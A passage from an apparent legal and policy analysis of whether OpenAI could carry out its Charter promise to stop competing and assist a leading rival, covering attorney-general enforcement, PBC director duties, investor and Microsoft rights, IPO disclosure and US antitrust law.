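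California has since sued OpenAI without relying on charity law or the memorandum. The Attorney General's 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities.

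The state could similarly claim that OpenAI kept advertising the clause without intending to honor it. The state would not have to prove that a rival is close to AGI, but it would need evidence of OpenAI's intentions, such as internal messages dismissing the promise. The remedy could also backfire, because a court would normally order a company to correct a misleading statement, and the simplest correction would be to withdraw the promise.

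Enforcement depends on elected officials who want to bring the case. Obsolete describes the restructuring as both a political and a legal question, and notes that the attorneys general could have blocked it but chose not to. California's lawsuit suggests that Attorney General Rob Bonta has become more willing to confront the company, at least over an attack that had already happened. A suit to make OpenAI help a competitor based on a forecast would be much harder to explain to voters.

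### OpenAI's new principles

In April 2026, six months after the restructuring, Altman published new principles for OpenAI that leave out the promise to yield. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares them with the Charter of 2018, when OpenAI concentrated on safety and the long-term risks of AGI. In the new principles, Altman put more weight on spreading power and prosperity, and defended the company's spending on data centres as necessary for making powerful AI widely available.

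The new principles may have replaced the Charter, and OpenAI's later statements support that reading. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", which it listed as democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The agenda does not mention the Charter. With the adaptability principle, OpenAI in effect warns that it will change its positions as it learns more, and a promise from 2018 is an obvious candidate for change. OpenAI could even cite the democratization principle as a reason not to yield, since it says there that it will resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", and lending its staff and chips to the front-runner might concentrate power further.

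The other reading is that the Charter still stands alongside the new principles. OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing the Charter, and Not For Private Gain found it still on the company's website in September 2026, with the clause intact. It is unconfirmed whether the Charter was still there in December. OpenAI said in the Charter that the document would guide it "throughout" the development of AGI, which is hard to reconcile with replacing it unannounced after eight years. The new principles also do not contradict the clause. Under resilience, OpenAI says it will work with other companies on the risks AI creates, and helping a careful rival would be an extreme case of that.

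The second reading is stronger legally, because OpenAI told California that the Charter describes the principles the PBC will use, and it could not cancel that statement by publishing a different list. The first reading is probably a more accurate guide to how OpenAI's managers think. The Charter's presence on the website is weak evidence that they still believe in it, because the memorandum requires them to keep it there.

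### The first mission report

OpenAI could clear this up in a few sentences in its PBC's progress report. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 update lists eight topics for the first report, and the sixth is the promise to stop competing and assist. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm whether it is still committed to the promise and to describe its preparations.

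This was the campaign's second attempt. In November 2025, it had asked OpenAI to immediately disclose any information about how the company would carry out the promise. Ten months later, the campaign found that OpenAI had given "little public indication" of how it regarded the obligation.

The campaign has a reason to press the point besides the small chance that OpenAI will yield. It complains that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. The clause is the clearest proof of the difference, because an organisation whose purpose was to build AGI could never promise to let someone else do it. The campaign said in 2025 that the mission "might require" OpenAI not to compete in some circumstances.

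OpenAI does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the report was by then more than a month late on the most natural reading of "at least annually". OpenAI could answer that the memorandum sets no date, and that companies usually report on a year a few months after it ends. An attorney general could raise the delay at the next quarterly meeting.

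When the report comes, OpenAI can leave the clause out without clearly breaching anything, because the memorandum only requires the report to demonstrate progress towards the mission. Confirming the promise would weaken any later argument that the April principles had replaced it. A plan for carrying out the promise would help an attorney general even more, because they could ask a court to hold OpenAI to its own definition of "close" or "assist" rather than asking the judge to supply one. OpenAI's lawyers have presumably noticed this, which gives the company a reason to say as little as possible.

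## What investors and commercial partners could do

An attorney general would struggle to make OpenAI yield to a rival, but investors might try to stop it from yielding because they would have a lot to lose. OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion in June 2026, according to AP's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), and much of that value depends on OpenAI staying at the frontier.

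### What directors owe shareholders

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Courts give them wide freedom to decide how to pursue profit, but much less freedom to stop pursuing it. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at the classified-ads site craigslist because its controlling shareholders openly aimed not to maximise the company's value. If an ordinary AI company stopped competing, its directors would therefore have to argue that stopping benefited shareholders as well as humanity.

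The duty is stricter when directors sell the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), uses Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' interests against its public benefit and other people's interests, but Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. It treats directors as having met their duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is easy to meet, and few shareholders can sue to enforce it because suing requires a 2% shareholding. At OpenAI's valuation, 2% is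 worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own far more than that. Amazon would probably qualify too if it completed the $50 billion investment that Directions on Microsoft reports it planned in February 2026.

Investors in OpenAI's earlier capped-profit company had a much weaker claim if it put its mission first, because they had signed terms that allowed it to. The company was a limited liability company, and Delaware lets such companies rewrite their managers' duties in the operating agreement. OpenAI used its agreement to rank the mission above profit. OpenAI also warned investors that they might never see a return, and that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

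PBC directors have no such overriding duty by default, as Not For Private Gain pointed out before the restructuring. Outside safety and security decisions, investors therefore gained the right to have the directors weigh their losses.

### Lawsuits after a vote to yield

Suppose the PBC's board votes to end frontier development and lend staff and computing capacity to Anthropic, and OpenAI's value falls by half, to $426 billion. The Foundation would lose about $96 billion, Microsoft $99 billion and the other shareholders $231 billion. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune, and its shares would still be worth over seven times that. Microsoft could still sue, but that gain would make it a less sympathetic plaintiff.

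| Claim | Who could bring it | If yielding is not a safety matter | If it is a safety matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directors failed to balance the interests | Shareholders with 2% between them | Weak if the board studied the losses and the alternatives | Very weak, because the directors may not consider the losses |
| The directors had a conflict of interest | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Fair if, say, a director owned Anthropic shares | About the same |
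| The board gave assets away for nothing | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf | Weak if OpenAI got something in return, fair if it didn't | Weak |
| OpenAI broke a contract | Microsoft, suppliers or customers | Depends on the contract | The same |
| OpenAI misled people who bought its shares | Those buyers | Fair if OpenAI never disclosed the clause | The same |

If the decision is an ordinary business matter, the directors have to show that they took shareholders' losses seriously. Good evidence would include an estimate of those losses, a comparison with milder options such as a pause, and a record of what they asked Anthropic for in return. They could also cite the Charter, which was public before any current investor put money in. A shareholder would then have to argue that no sensible person could have accepted such a loss to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. That argument would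 be hard to win against a company whose stated purpose is to ensure AGI benefits humanity.

If the decision is a safety matter, the mission-only rule prevents the board from considering shareholders' losses. Microsoft's main remaining argument would be that the board had wrongly classified the decision as a safety matter.

Shareholders would struggle to prove that directors who voted to stop competing and assist a rival had been disloyal. The directors' ties to OpenAI's suppliers and customers give them a reason to keep competing, so they would be voting against their own interests. Shareholders could argue instead that the directors who also sit on the Foundation's board had served the Foundation rather than the company, but the Foundation would have lost $96 billion from the vote.

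The more realistic danger is delay. A judge can easily order OpenAI not to transfer chips or models until a trial is over. If the order lasted six months, it would use up a quarter of the two years in the Charter's example. A judge could hardly order OpenAI to resume frontier research, because that would mean supervising the research. OpenAI could therefore probably stop competing despite a lawsuit, but investors might delay the assistance.

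### Removing directors and withholding money

Shareholders can also act without going to court, but a new investor could not simply buy the right to choose the PBC's board. The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its ordinary shares. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole financial stake and still control the board. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the certificate requires the PBC to get the Foundation's approval before issuing more Class N stock. The PBC also needs approval to issue any other new stock that can vote on directors, with exceptions such as Class B shares issued in an acquisition.

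Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they could use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. That would be difficult if the Foundation voted its 22.5% against the removal, because the other side would need 66.7% out of the remaining 77.5%. It would have to win all of Microsoft's 23.3% and about 80% of the shares owned by employees and other investors. Those employees and investors have only 54.2% between them, so Microsoft could block any removal the Foundation opposed.

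Even in a successful revolt, the other shareholders could remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. On a board of nine, they could remove three immediately and three more a year later. The Foundation would appoint all the replacements and could choose people who also favoured yielding, so the shareholders could put pressure on directors but could not install a board of their own.

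The Foundation might not want to resist them, though, because yielding to a rival would probably make its warrant worthless. The tenfold rise the warrant requires equals about 16.6% a year for 15 years. When the Foundation received the warrant, its 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. The company would therefore have to reach a value of around $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same.

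The Foundation could reduce this conflict by gradually replacing its OpenAI shares with other investments. The sales would have to start well before any decision to yield, since once OpenAI is listed, selling shares because of a secret plan to stop competing would be insider trading.

Investors can also refuse to provide more money. AP quotes the analyst Nate Elliott, who said in June that OpenAI "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needs. New investors could demand terms that make yielding more expensive, such as a right to their money back if OpenAI stops frontier development. The threat to withhold money would be strongest while the board was still deciding whether to yield, because a lab that had stopped training larger models would need much less new capital, although it would still have to pay for computing it had already ordered.

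Formal rights may matter less than these numbers suggest. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report that investors considered suing after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Those investors had few rights under the capped-profit structure, but Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A board that tried to yield could face the same threat, and it would be in a weaker position than the 2023 board because many of its researchers would already have less to do.

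### Microsoft's rights to the technology

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI used to be a serious obstacle to sharing models with a rival. Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. A stop-and-assist deal would by definition happen before OpenAI reached AGI, so OpenAI would probably have needed Microsoft's permission to give a model's weights to Anthropic.

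That changed in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The trade publication PPC Land concludes that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching the agreement. This seems right about the licence, but the full contract is not public and may well contain confidentiality terms covering technology the two companies developed together.

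If OpenAI stopped, Microsoft's licence could also help it take OpenAI's place as a competitor to the leading project, a problem the Charter does not address. According to PPC Land's account of the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept rights to model weights, model architecture and fine-tuning code, among other things, separately from its shorter-lived rights to confidential research methods. Microsoft would still have OpenAI's latest models and enough engineers and chips to develop them further, unless the contract forbids it. It could also hire many of the researchers who left OpenAI. Ideally, a stop-and-assist agreement would therefore include Microsoft, but Microsoft has not promised to yield to anyone.

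OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). The payments last through 2030, up to a total cap. If yielding cut OpenAI's revenue by $10 billion a year, Microsoft would receive $2 billion a year less until the payments reached the cap or ended in 2030. The announced terms do not oblige OpenAI to maintain its revenue or produce better models. OpenAI has promised to ship its products first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but it would not break that promise by ceasing to ship products.

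Microsoft could still obstruct a stop-and-assist deal. OpenAI listed its dependence on Microsoft for money and computing power as a major risk in a private document for investors, which CNBC saw and Fahrutdinov summarises. But when OpenAI gave Amazon the exclusive right among outside cloud companies to distribute its platform for AI agents, Microsoft hinted at a dispute but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed the looser terms two months later. Microsoft would lose far more from a stop-and-assist deal, so this is only mild evidence that it would negotiate.

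### Staff, computing contracts and customers

OpenAI could lend researchers to a rival without asking its shareholders, since staffing is a decision for managers and the board. It would need to check that the researchers did not take Microsoft's or a customer's secrets with them. Licensing a model would normally need only the board's approval, while a merger or a sale of substantially all of OpenAI's assets would also need a shareholder vote. OpenAI would therefore face the fewest obstacles if it assisted by lending researchers and licensing models rather than by merging.

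Computing contracts would be a burden for a lab that stopped competing, because large ones often require the customer to pay whether or not it uses the chips. Besides its contract with Cerebras, OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. If it stopped, OpenAI could offer its spare capacity to the leading project, but cloud companies can usually veto such transfers.

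In this case the cloud company might gladly agree. Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing by October 2026 and will need more, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it would be moving chips from one company it part-owns to another. If the leading project were a Chinese lab or a company that Amazon saw as a threat, the same contract could block the help completely.

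Customers have the least power over the decision. Brockman said in November that most of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). These customers often have contracts that guarantee a level of service, and some may have paid for access to future models. They could claim refunds or damages if OpenAI withdrew its products, but most would have little to sue over if it kept its existing models running.

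### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US government could object to assistance even if every private partner agreed. In February 2026, President Trump announced an order for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

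A supply-chain designation is meant to keep a company's products out of military systems, so OpenAI would not obviously violate it by lending Anthropic testers or chips. But if OpenAI stopped improving its own models and supplied Claude to its customers instead, it could not include Claude in its work for the Pentagon. A merger would be worse, because the combined company might inherit the designation and lose OpenAI's existing military contracts.

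Officials could also pressure OpenAI even if they had no legal basis for forbidding the deal. For example, they could decline to renew its contracts or warn other contractors against using it. Anthropic warns in its filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases however the litigation ends. OpenAI's board would have to consider that helping Anthropic might expose OpenAI to some of the same treatment.

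OpenAI's board could also regard Anthropic's refusal as evidence that it meets the Charter's condition of being value-aligned, because the Charter opposes uses of AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The refusal would then make Anthropic a better candidate for assistance, but also make assisting it more expensive. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. If the government took over Anthropic during an agreement, OpenAI would be helping a government project whose values it had never assessed.

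### What a public listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026, and said some things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. By September, Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). Brockman expects the company to be ready in 2027.

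A stock market listing would make it much easier for OpenAI's shareholders to sue. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation need to hold only $2 million of its stock to bring a case, while at OpenAI today they would need $17 billion. Any large fund would qualify after a listing. Courts would judge the directors by the same lenient test, but the company would have to defend many more cases.

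OpenAI would also have to decide what to tell investors about the clause. A company selling shares to the public must disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Courts judge the importance of an uncertain event by both its likelihood and the size of its effect. A 1% chance of losing half of OpenAI's value is an expected loss of about $4.3 billion, which would be hard to call trivial. If OpenAI left the clause out of its prospectus and later yielded to a rival, people who bought shares in the offering could sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

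A clear warning in the prospectus that OpenAI might stop competing and help a rival would protect the board, because investors who had read it could not easily complain when OpenAI did so. Their position would be closer to that of the capped-profit company's investors. But the warning would also commit OpenAI to a public view of its promise. If OpenAI described the clause as binding, an attorney general could quote the prospectus in court. The attorney general would want an explanation if OpenAI described it as obsolete. OpenAI's lawyers will probably prefer a general statement that the company may put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns.

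OpenAI's prospectus was still confidential in early December, so outsiders could not check whether it disclosed the stop-and-assist clause. Fahrutdinov's summary of the earlier investor document lists the public benefit corporation structure as a risk but does not mention the clause. Aguilar and Bracy belong to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose each governance risk and what it could cost investors. The coalition made this request while the commission was proposing lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable new listings.

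On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it must "balance" their financial interests against its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. This wording does not put the mission above profit. OpenAI's certificate goes further in putting the mission first, at least for safety decisions.

Anthropic's founders would be better protected from angry investors than OpenAI's board is. They control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth. Ortutay notes that the fourth also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Outside shareholders could do little to stop Anthropic from yielding to a rival, but a founder who opposed yielding would be just as hard to overrule.

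Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. By this account, Anthropic will slow its frontier work only if the rest of the industry does too, and it tells investors it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company that has sold shares on that basis would find it awkward to announce a year later that it was going to stop competing.

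Being a public benefit corporation has not obviously hurt Anthropic's share price. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares for that reason. In November, the company sold shares at $83 each, above the expected range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the price rose on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

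Investors may not expect the balancing duty to cost them much. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Yielding to a rival would be about the most costly decision a company could make for the public benefit. A listed company would generally have to disclose a signed agreement within four business days. Its share price would fall at once, reducing the savings of every employee who owned shares, and would not show any reduction in the danger from AGI.

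## How antitrust law treats an agreement to stop competing

Antitrust law protects competition between companies, and the stop-and-assist clause is a promise to end some of it. OpenAI's directors could therefore break the law by carrying out the clause, even if every investor and partner supported the decision.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. According to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), the main disputes are often over whether an agreement exists, which test the court should use and whether the restraint is unreasonable.

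Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement, which can be a signed contract or an unwritten understanding. A company that decides alone to make less or leave a market does not violate it, however much its customers suffer. Competitors may also watch and copy each other. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because this behaviour did not by itself suggest that the companies had agreed to it.

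Once a plaintiff has proved that an agreement exists, the test the court applies often decides the case. Under the per se rule, the court condemns the agreement without asking whether it did any harm or had good reasons. The rule covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. Courts sometimes shorten this analysis to a "quick look" when the harm is obvious.

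The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases, and the department can also prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers each overpaid by $2 a month for a year, they would lose $1.2 billion and could claim $3.6 billion. Any company that joined the agreement could have to pay the whole sum.

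The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that state antitrust enforcers have not always followed their federal counterparts. A sympathetic federal administration therefore could not protect OpenAI on its own.

### Felstead's analysis of the clause

The antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead gives the most detailed American analysis of the clause in a November 2025 paper. Felstead first considers a promise only to "stop competing". The public would have fewer products to choose from, but OpenAI could keep that promise without anyone's cooperation, so there would be no agreement for Section 1 to forbid.

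But OpenAI also promises to "start assisting" the rival. Felstead reasons that the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, especially since the Charter expects "case-by-case agreements". If the two labs signed one, a court might see it as an agreement between competitors to limit the production and release of a product. Because the Charter's conditions are so vague and a real case would depend on the details, Felstead says only that the clause could raise antitrust issues.

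The argument about stopping alone is solid, but the argument about assisting is right only for most kinds of help. OpenAI could help without asking the rival's permission by publishing its safety methods or by cancelling its orders for chips that the rival wants to rent.

The argument also depends on the halt being part of the deal. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop, and later sign a separate contract that lends the rival testers and doesn't mention stopping. Taken alone, that contract would not restrict anyone's output. A plaintiff would reply that the two steps were one bargain, and could quote the Charter, where OpenAI promises both in the same sentence. That would be hard to rebut if the labs had been negotiating before OpenAI stopped.

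In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court held a deal with a similar outline unlawful on its face. Two companies had competed to sell bar exam courses in Georgia. One withdrew from the state, licensed its materials and brand to the other, and took a share of the other's revenue. The price of a course rose from $150 to over $400.

The company that stayed in Georgia had also promised to keep out of the rest of the country, whereas OpenAI's promise restrains only OpenAI. That difference might help OpenAI a little. But if OpenAI licensed its technology to Anthropic and OpenAI's shareholders received part of Anthropic's profits, a judge would probably see the deal as similar to the Georgia agreement.

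### A scale of risk

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing", a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models until they had all met certain safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. The last column of the table below adds the closest equivalent for OpenAI's clause.

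| Version | What the labs commit to | Felstead's assessment | Equivalent for the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing requirement | Obeying a law that makes them pause | No violation | A law orders OpenAI to stop |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little concern, because there is no agreement | OpenAI stops by its own decision |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs with the same auditor and pauses if any lab's model fails | Works much like a joint restriction, but the labs could argue for the rule of reason | Both labs hire one assessor, whose finding obliges OpenAI to stop |
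| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to pause | Considerable risk under the per se rule | OpenAI and the rival sign a contract to halt and assist |

The auditor helps because it is independent and applies objective tests, so it has less room to serve the labs' commercial interests. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so Felstead does not consider this version safe.

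OpenAI's clause would be harder than a coordinated pause for a judge to see as a safety measure, because it takes effect when a competitor is winning rather than when a test finds something dangerous. However, the clause would let the leading project keep building and selling as much as it liked, while a coordinated pause would hold back every lab that took part.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause work are also proof that competitors made an agreement. This makes an effective pause easier to attack in court. The same is true of a stop-and-assist contract. One with a fixed term and an outside assessor would be excellent evidence for a plaintiff, whereas OpenAI's vague promise is nearly useless to one.

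### Whether the public promise invites an agreement

OpenAI published its promise, and a competitor could treat it as an offer. Under Section 1, an offer that nobody has accepted is not an agreement. The FTC has wider powers under its own statute, which forbids "unfair methods of competition", and has used them against companies that invited a competitor to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis had told stock analysts on a call that it would stop competing on price with its only major competitor if the competitor did the same.

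Unlike Valassis, OpenAI did not ask a competitor to hold back. A rival could respond to OpenAI's clause by competing even harder, since OpenAI would yield to whoever is ahead. The 2018 text is therefore a weak basis for a case on its own.

The antitrust risk would grow if other labs published similar promises. Each lab could then expect the others to stop competing in certain circumstances, and a plaintiff would look for phone calls or meetings showing that the labs had arranged this. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a September 2026 lawsuit over calls for an AI slowdown, relies on public statements instead. It treats an essay as the offer and a response to it as acceptance.

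A mutual promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to negotiate in good faith would make the promise to stop competing easier to enforce under contract law. But it would also supply the agreement that Section 1 requires, possibly years before either lab had stopped competing.

### Restraints that serve a joint project

Courts are more lenient when companies restrict competition to make a real joint project work. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) discusses how this applies to AI companies that pool computing power or work together on safety.

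In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), two retailers, one selling appliances and the other building materials, planned neighbouring stores and agreed not to sell each other's main products. A federal appeals court refused to apply the per se rule, because each retailer might have stayed out of the project if the other could take its customers. The agreement made possible a new pair of stores that would attract more shoppers together.

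The Justice Department and the FTC took a similar approach in guidelines they issued in 2000. They would apply the rule of reason to a restriction "reasonably necessary" to a productive joint project, even if they would otherwise consider it illegal per se. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, but the court decisions they relied on still stand.

The difficulty with OpenAI's clause is that the halt does not serve the assistance. Suppose OpenAI lends Anthropic 150 testers, who see Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to let them in unless they agreed not to work on OpenAI's competing models for a year afterwards. But it would not need OpenAI to end all its frontier research. OpenAI's stated reason for stopping is to end the race, so the halt is a main purpose of the deal.

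OpenAI and Anthropic would have a better case if each put researchers and chips into a joint laboratory to build AGI, because some limit on competing with it would be normal. A court would still ask whether it was necessary for the two companies to stop all of their own work. They would also have to show that the laboratory was a working business and not a cover for OpenAI's exit.

### Safety as a justification

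The closest Supreme Court precedent on safety is unfavourable to OpenAI. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cited the decision as a warning to AI labs that wanted to cooperate.

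The Court rejected the engineers' argument while explaining the rule of reason, which lets defendants argue that their agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public. OpenAI's stated worry about a rushed race closely resembles the engineers' argument. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court again declined to make an exception for restraints that serve a social purpose.

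The Supreme Court took a more flexible approach in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. Such a limit on output would normally be illegal per se, but the Court applied the rule of reason. Teams cannot hold a match unless they agree on rules, so some restraints in sport are "essential if the product is to be available at all".

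OpenAI could argue that safe AGI, like college football, is a product that competitors can deliver only by agreeing on limits, but the comparison is weak because a lab can build AGI alone, while a football team needs an opponent. The argument works better for a shared testing programme, which needs common rules. Even so, the college sports body lost its case because the Court found that its television limits raised prices and reduced output without a good enough reason.

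Felstead suggests that courts might relax the per se rule for arrangements they have little experience with. The Court has sometimes done so, though it said in the 1984 case that inexperience was not its reason. Inexperience with an industry is not enough. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that courts knew little about the economics of health care, and the Court applied the per se rule anyway. OpenAI would therefore need to show that a stop-and-assist contract is itself a new kind of agreement.

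OpenAI's best argument is that AI differs in who bears the risk. A client chooses which engineer to hire, but a catastrophe caused by AGI could kill people who never bought anything from an AI company, and competition gives a lab little reason to protect them. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient toward pauses that outsiders monitor and that begin only after a failed safety test. But bystanders were also in danger in the engineers' case, since anyone can cross a badly built bridge, so OpenAI would have to rely on the scale of the harm.

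Even under the rule of reason, OpenAI would struggle at the last step. It could credibly say that lending testers makes the rival's models safer, and safety is part of a product's quality. The plaintiff would answer that OpenAI could lend the testers and keep competing. To justify stopping, OpenAI would need to argue that the race itself was dangerous, an argument the 1978 decision largely rules out. If the case reached judgment, the court would therefore probably rule against a contract to halt and assist.

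OpenAI's lawyers might advise against signing even if they thought they could win. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that uncertainty can deter labs from cooperation that a court would eventually allow. A lawsuit could also easily last longer than the two years in the Charter's example.

### Three ways to carry out the clause

OpenAI could stop by its own decision, sign a contract with the leading project, or merge with it.

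| | Unilateral halt | Contract to halt and assist | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main US law | Section 1 does not apply without an agreement | Section 1, possibly under the per se rule | Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition |
| Waiting period | None | Usually none | At least 30 days, and often about a year for a contested deal |
| Sharing information | No private talks with the rival about whether or when to stop | Only what the joint work needs | Strict limits until the merger closes |
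| Main legal danger | Evidence of a hidden understanding | Triple damages and court orders | A court blocks the deal |
| Help for the rival | Only what OpenAI can give everyone | Staff, chips and technology | Everything |

A unilateral halt is by far the safest option under antitrust law, but OpenAI would have to be careful how it told the rival. OpenAI could announce the halt publicly and let an assessor publish confirmation, but it should not privately ask what the rival would do in return.

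A merger would avoid some Section 1 problems, because the law treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one company, which cannot conspire with itself. Two labs that merged completely could therefore agree to end a research programme, which might be illegal if they were still separate companies. But they would first have to get the merger approved.

A merger would be difficult. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the federal antitrust agencies presume that a merger harms competition if the merged company would have over 30% of a market and the merger would raise a standard index of concentration by more than 100 points. The increase is twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 25% of the market for frontier models, the merged company would have 50% and the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 25, or 1,250 points. The companies could argue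 that merging would improve safety, but they would have to prove that they couldn't achieve this without a merger.

If OpenAI had already stopped competing on its own, and most of its researchers had left, its lawyers could argue that the merger removed little competition. The antitrust agencies would want to know whether OpenAI had stopped because it expected to merge.

Merging companies must also remain independent until the waiting period ends. Breaking this rule is called gun-jumping. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million after the FTC alleged that two of them had taken control of the third too early, while buying it, and halted some of its drilling. If Anthropic told OpenAI to halt a training run while the agencies were still reviewing their merger, that would be much the same. If the review lasted a year, OpenAI could stop during that time only if it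 made the decision alone.

OpenAI might trigger merger review without buying or selling a company. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection in 2024 and licensed its technology, European authorities decided that such a deal could in principle count as a merger. *AI Talks* (2025), a presentation by the law firm Cooley, lists the hiring of nearly all the staff together with a non-exclusive licence as the basis for the EU's view, and the hiring of core staff with their know-how as the basis for Britain's. OpenAI could lend 150 testers without coming near these standards, but sending Anthropic most of its engineers along with a licence to its models might meet them.

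Regulators have rarely found that they had power over such deals. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) counts eight transactions between leading AI labs and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law. But most of these deals linked a lab to a supplier or investor, and regulators would probably look more closely at a deal that removed one of the two leading labs.

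Every route limits what the labs can tell each other. Felstead notes that information such as release dates and pricing plans could help competitors coordinate, and that a lab might infer these from access to another lab's unreleased models. Under a stop-and-assist contract, the labs would have to share some information of this kind, because the leading project would want to know which training runs OpenAI had cancelled.

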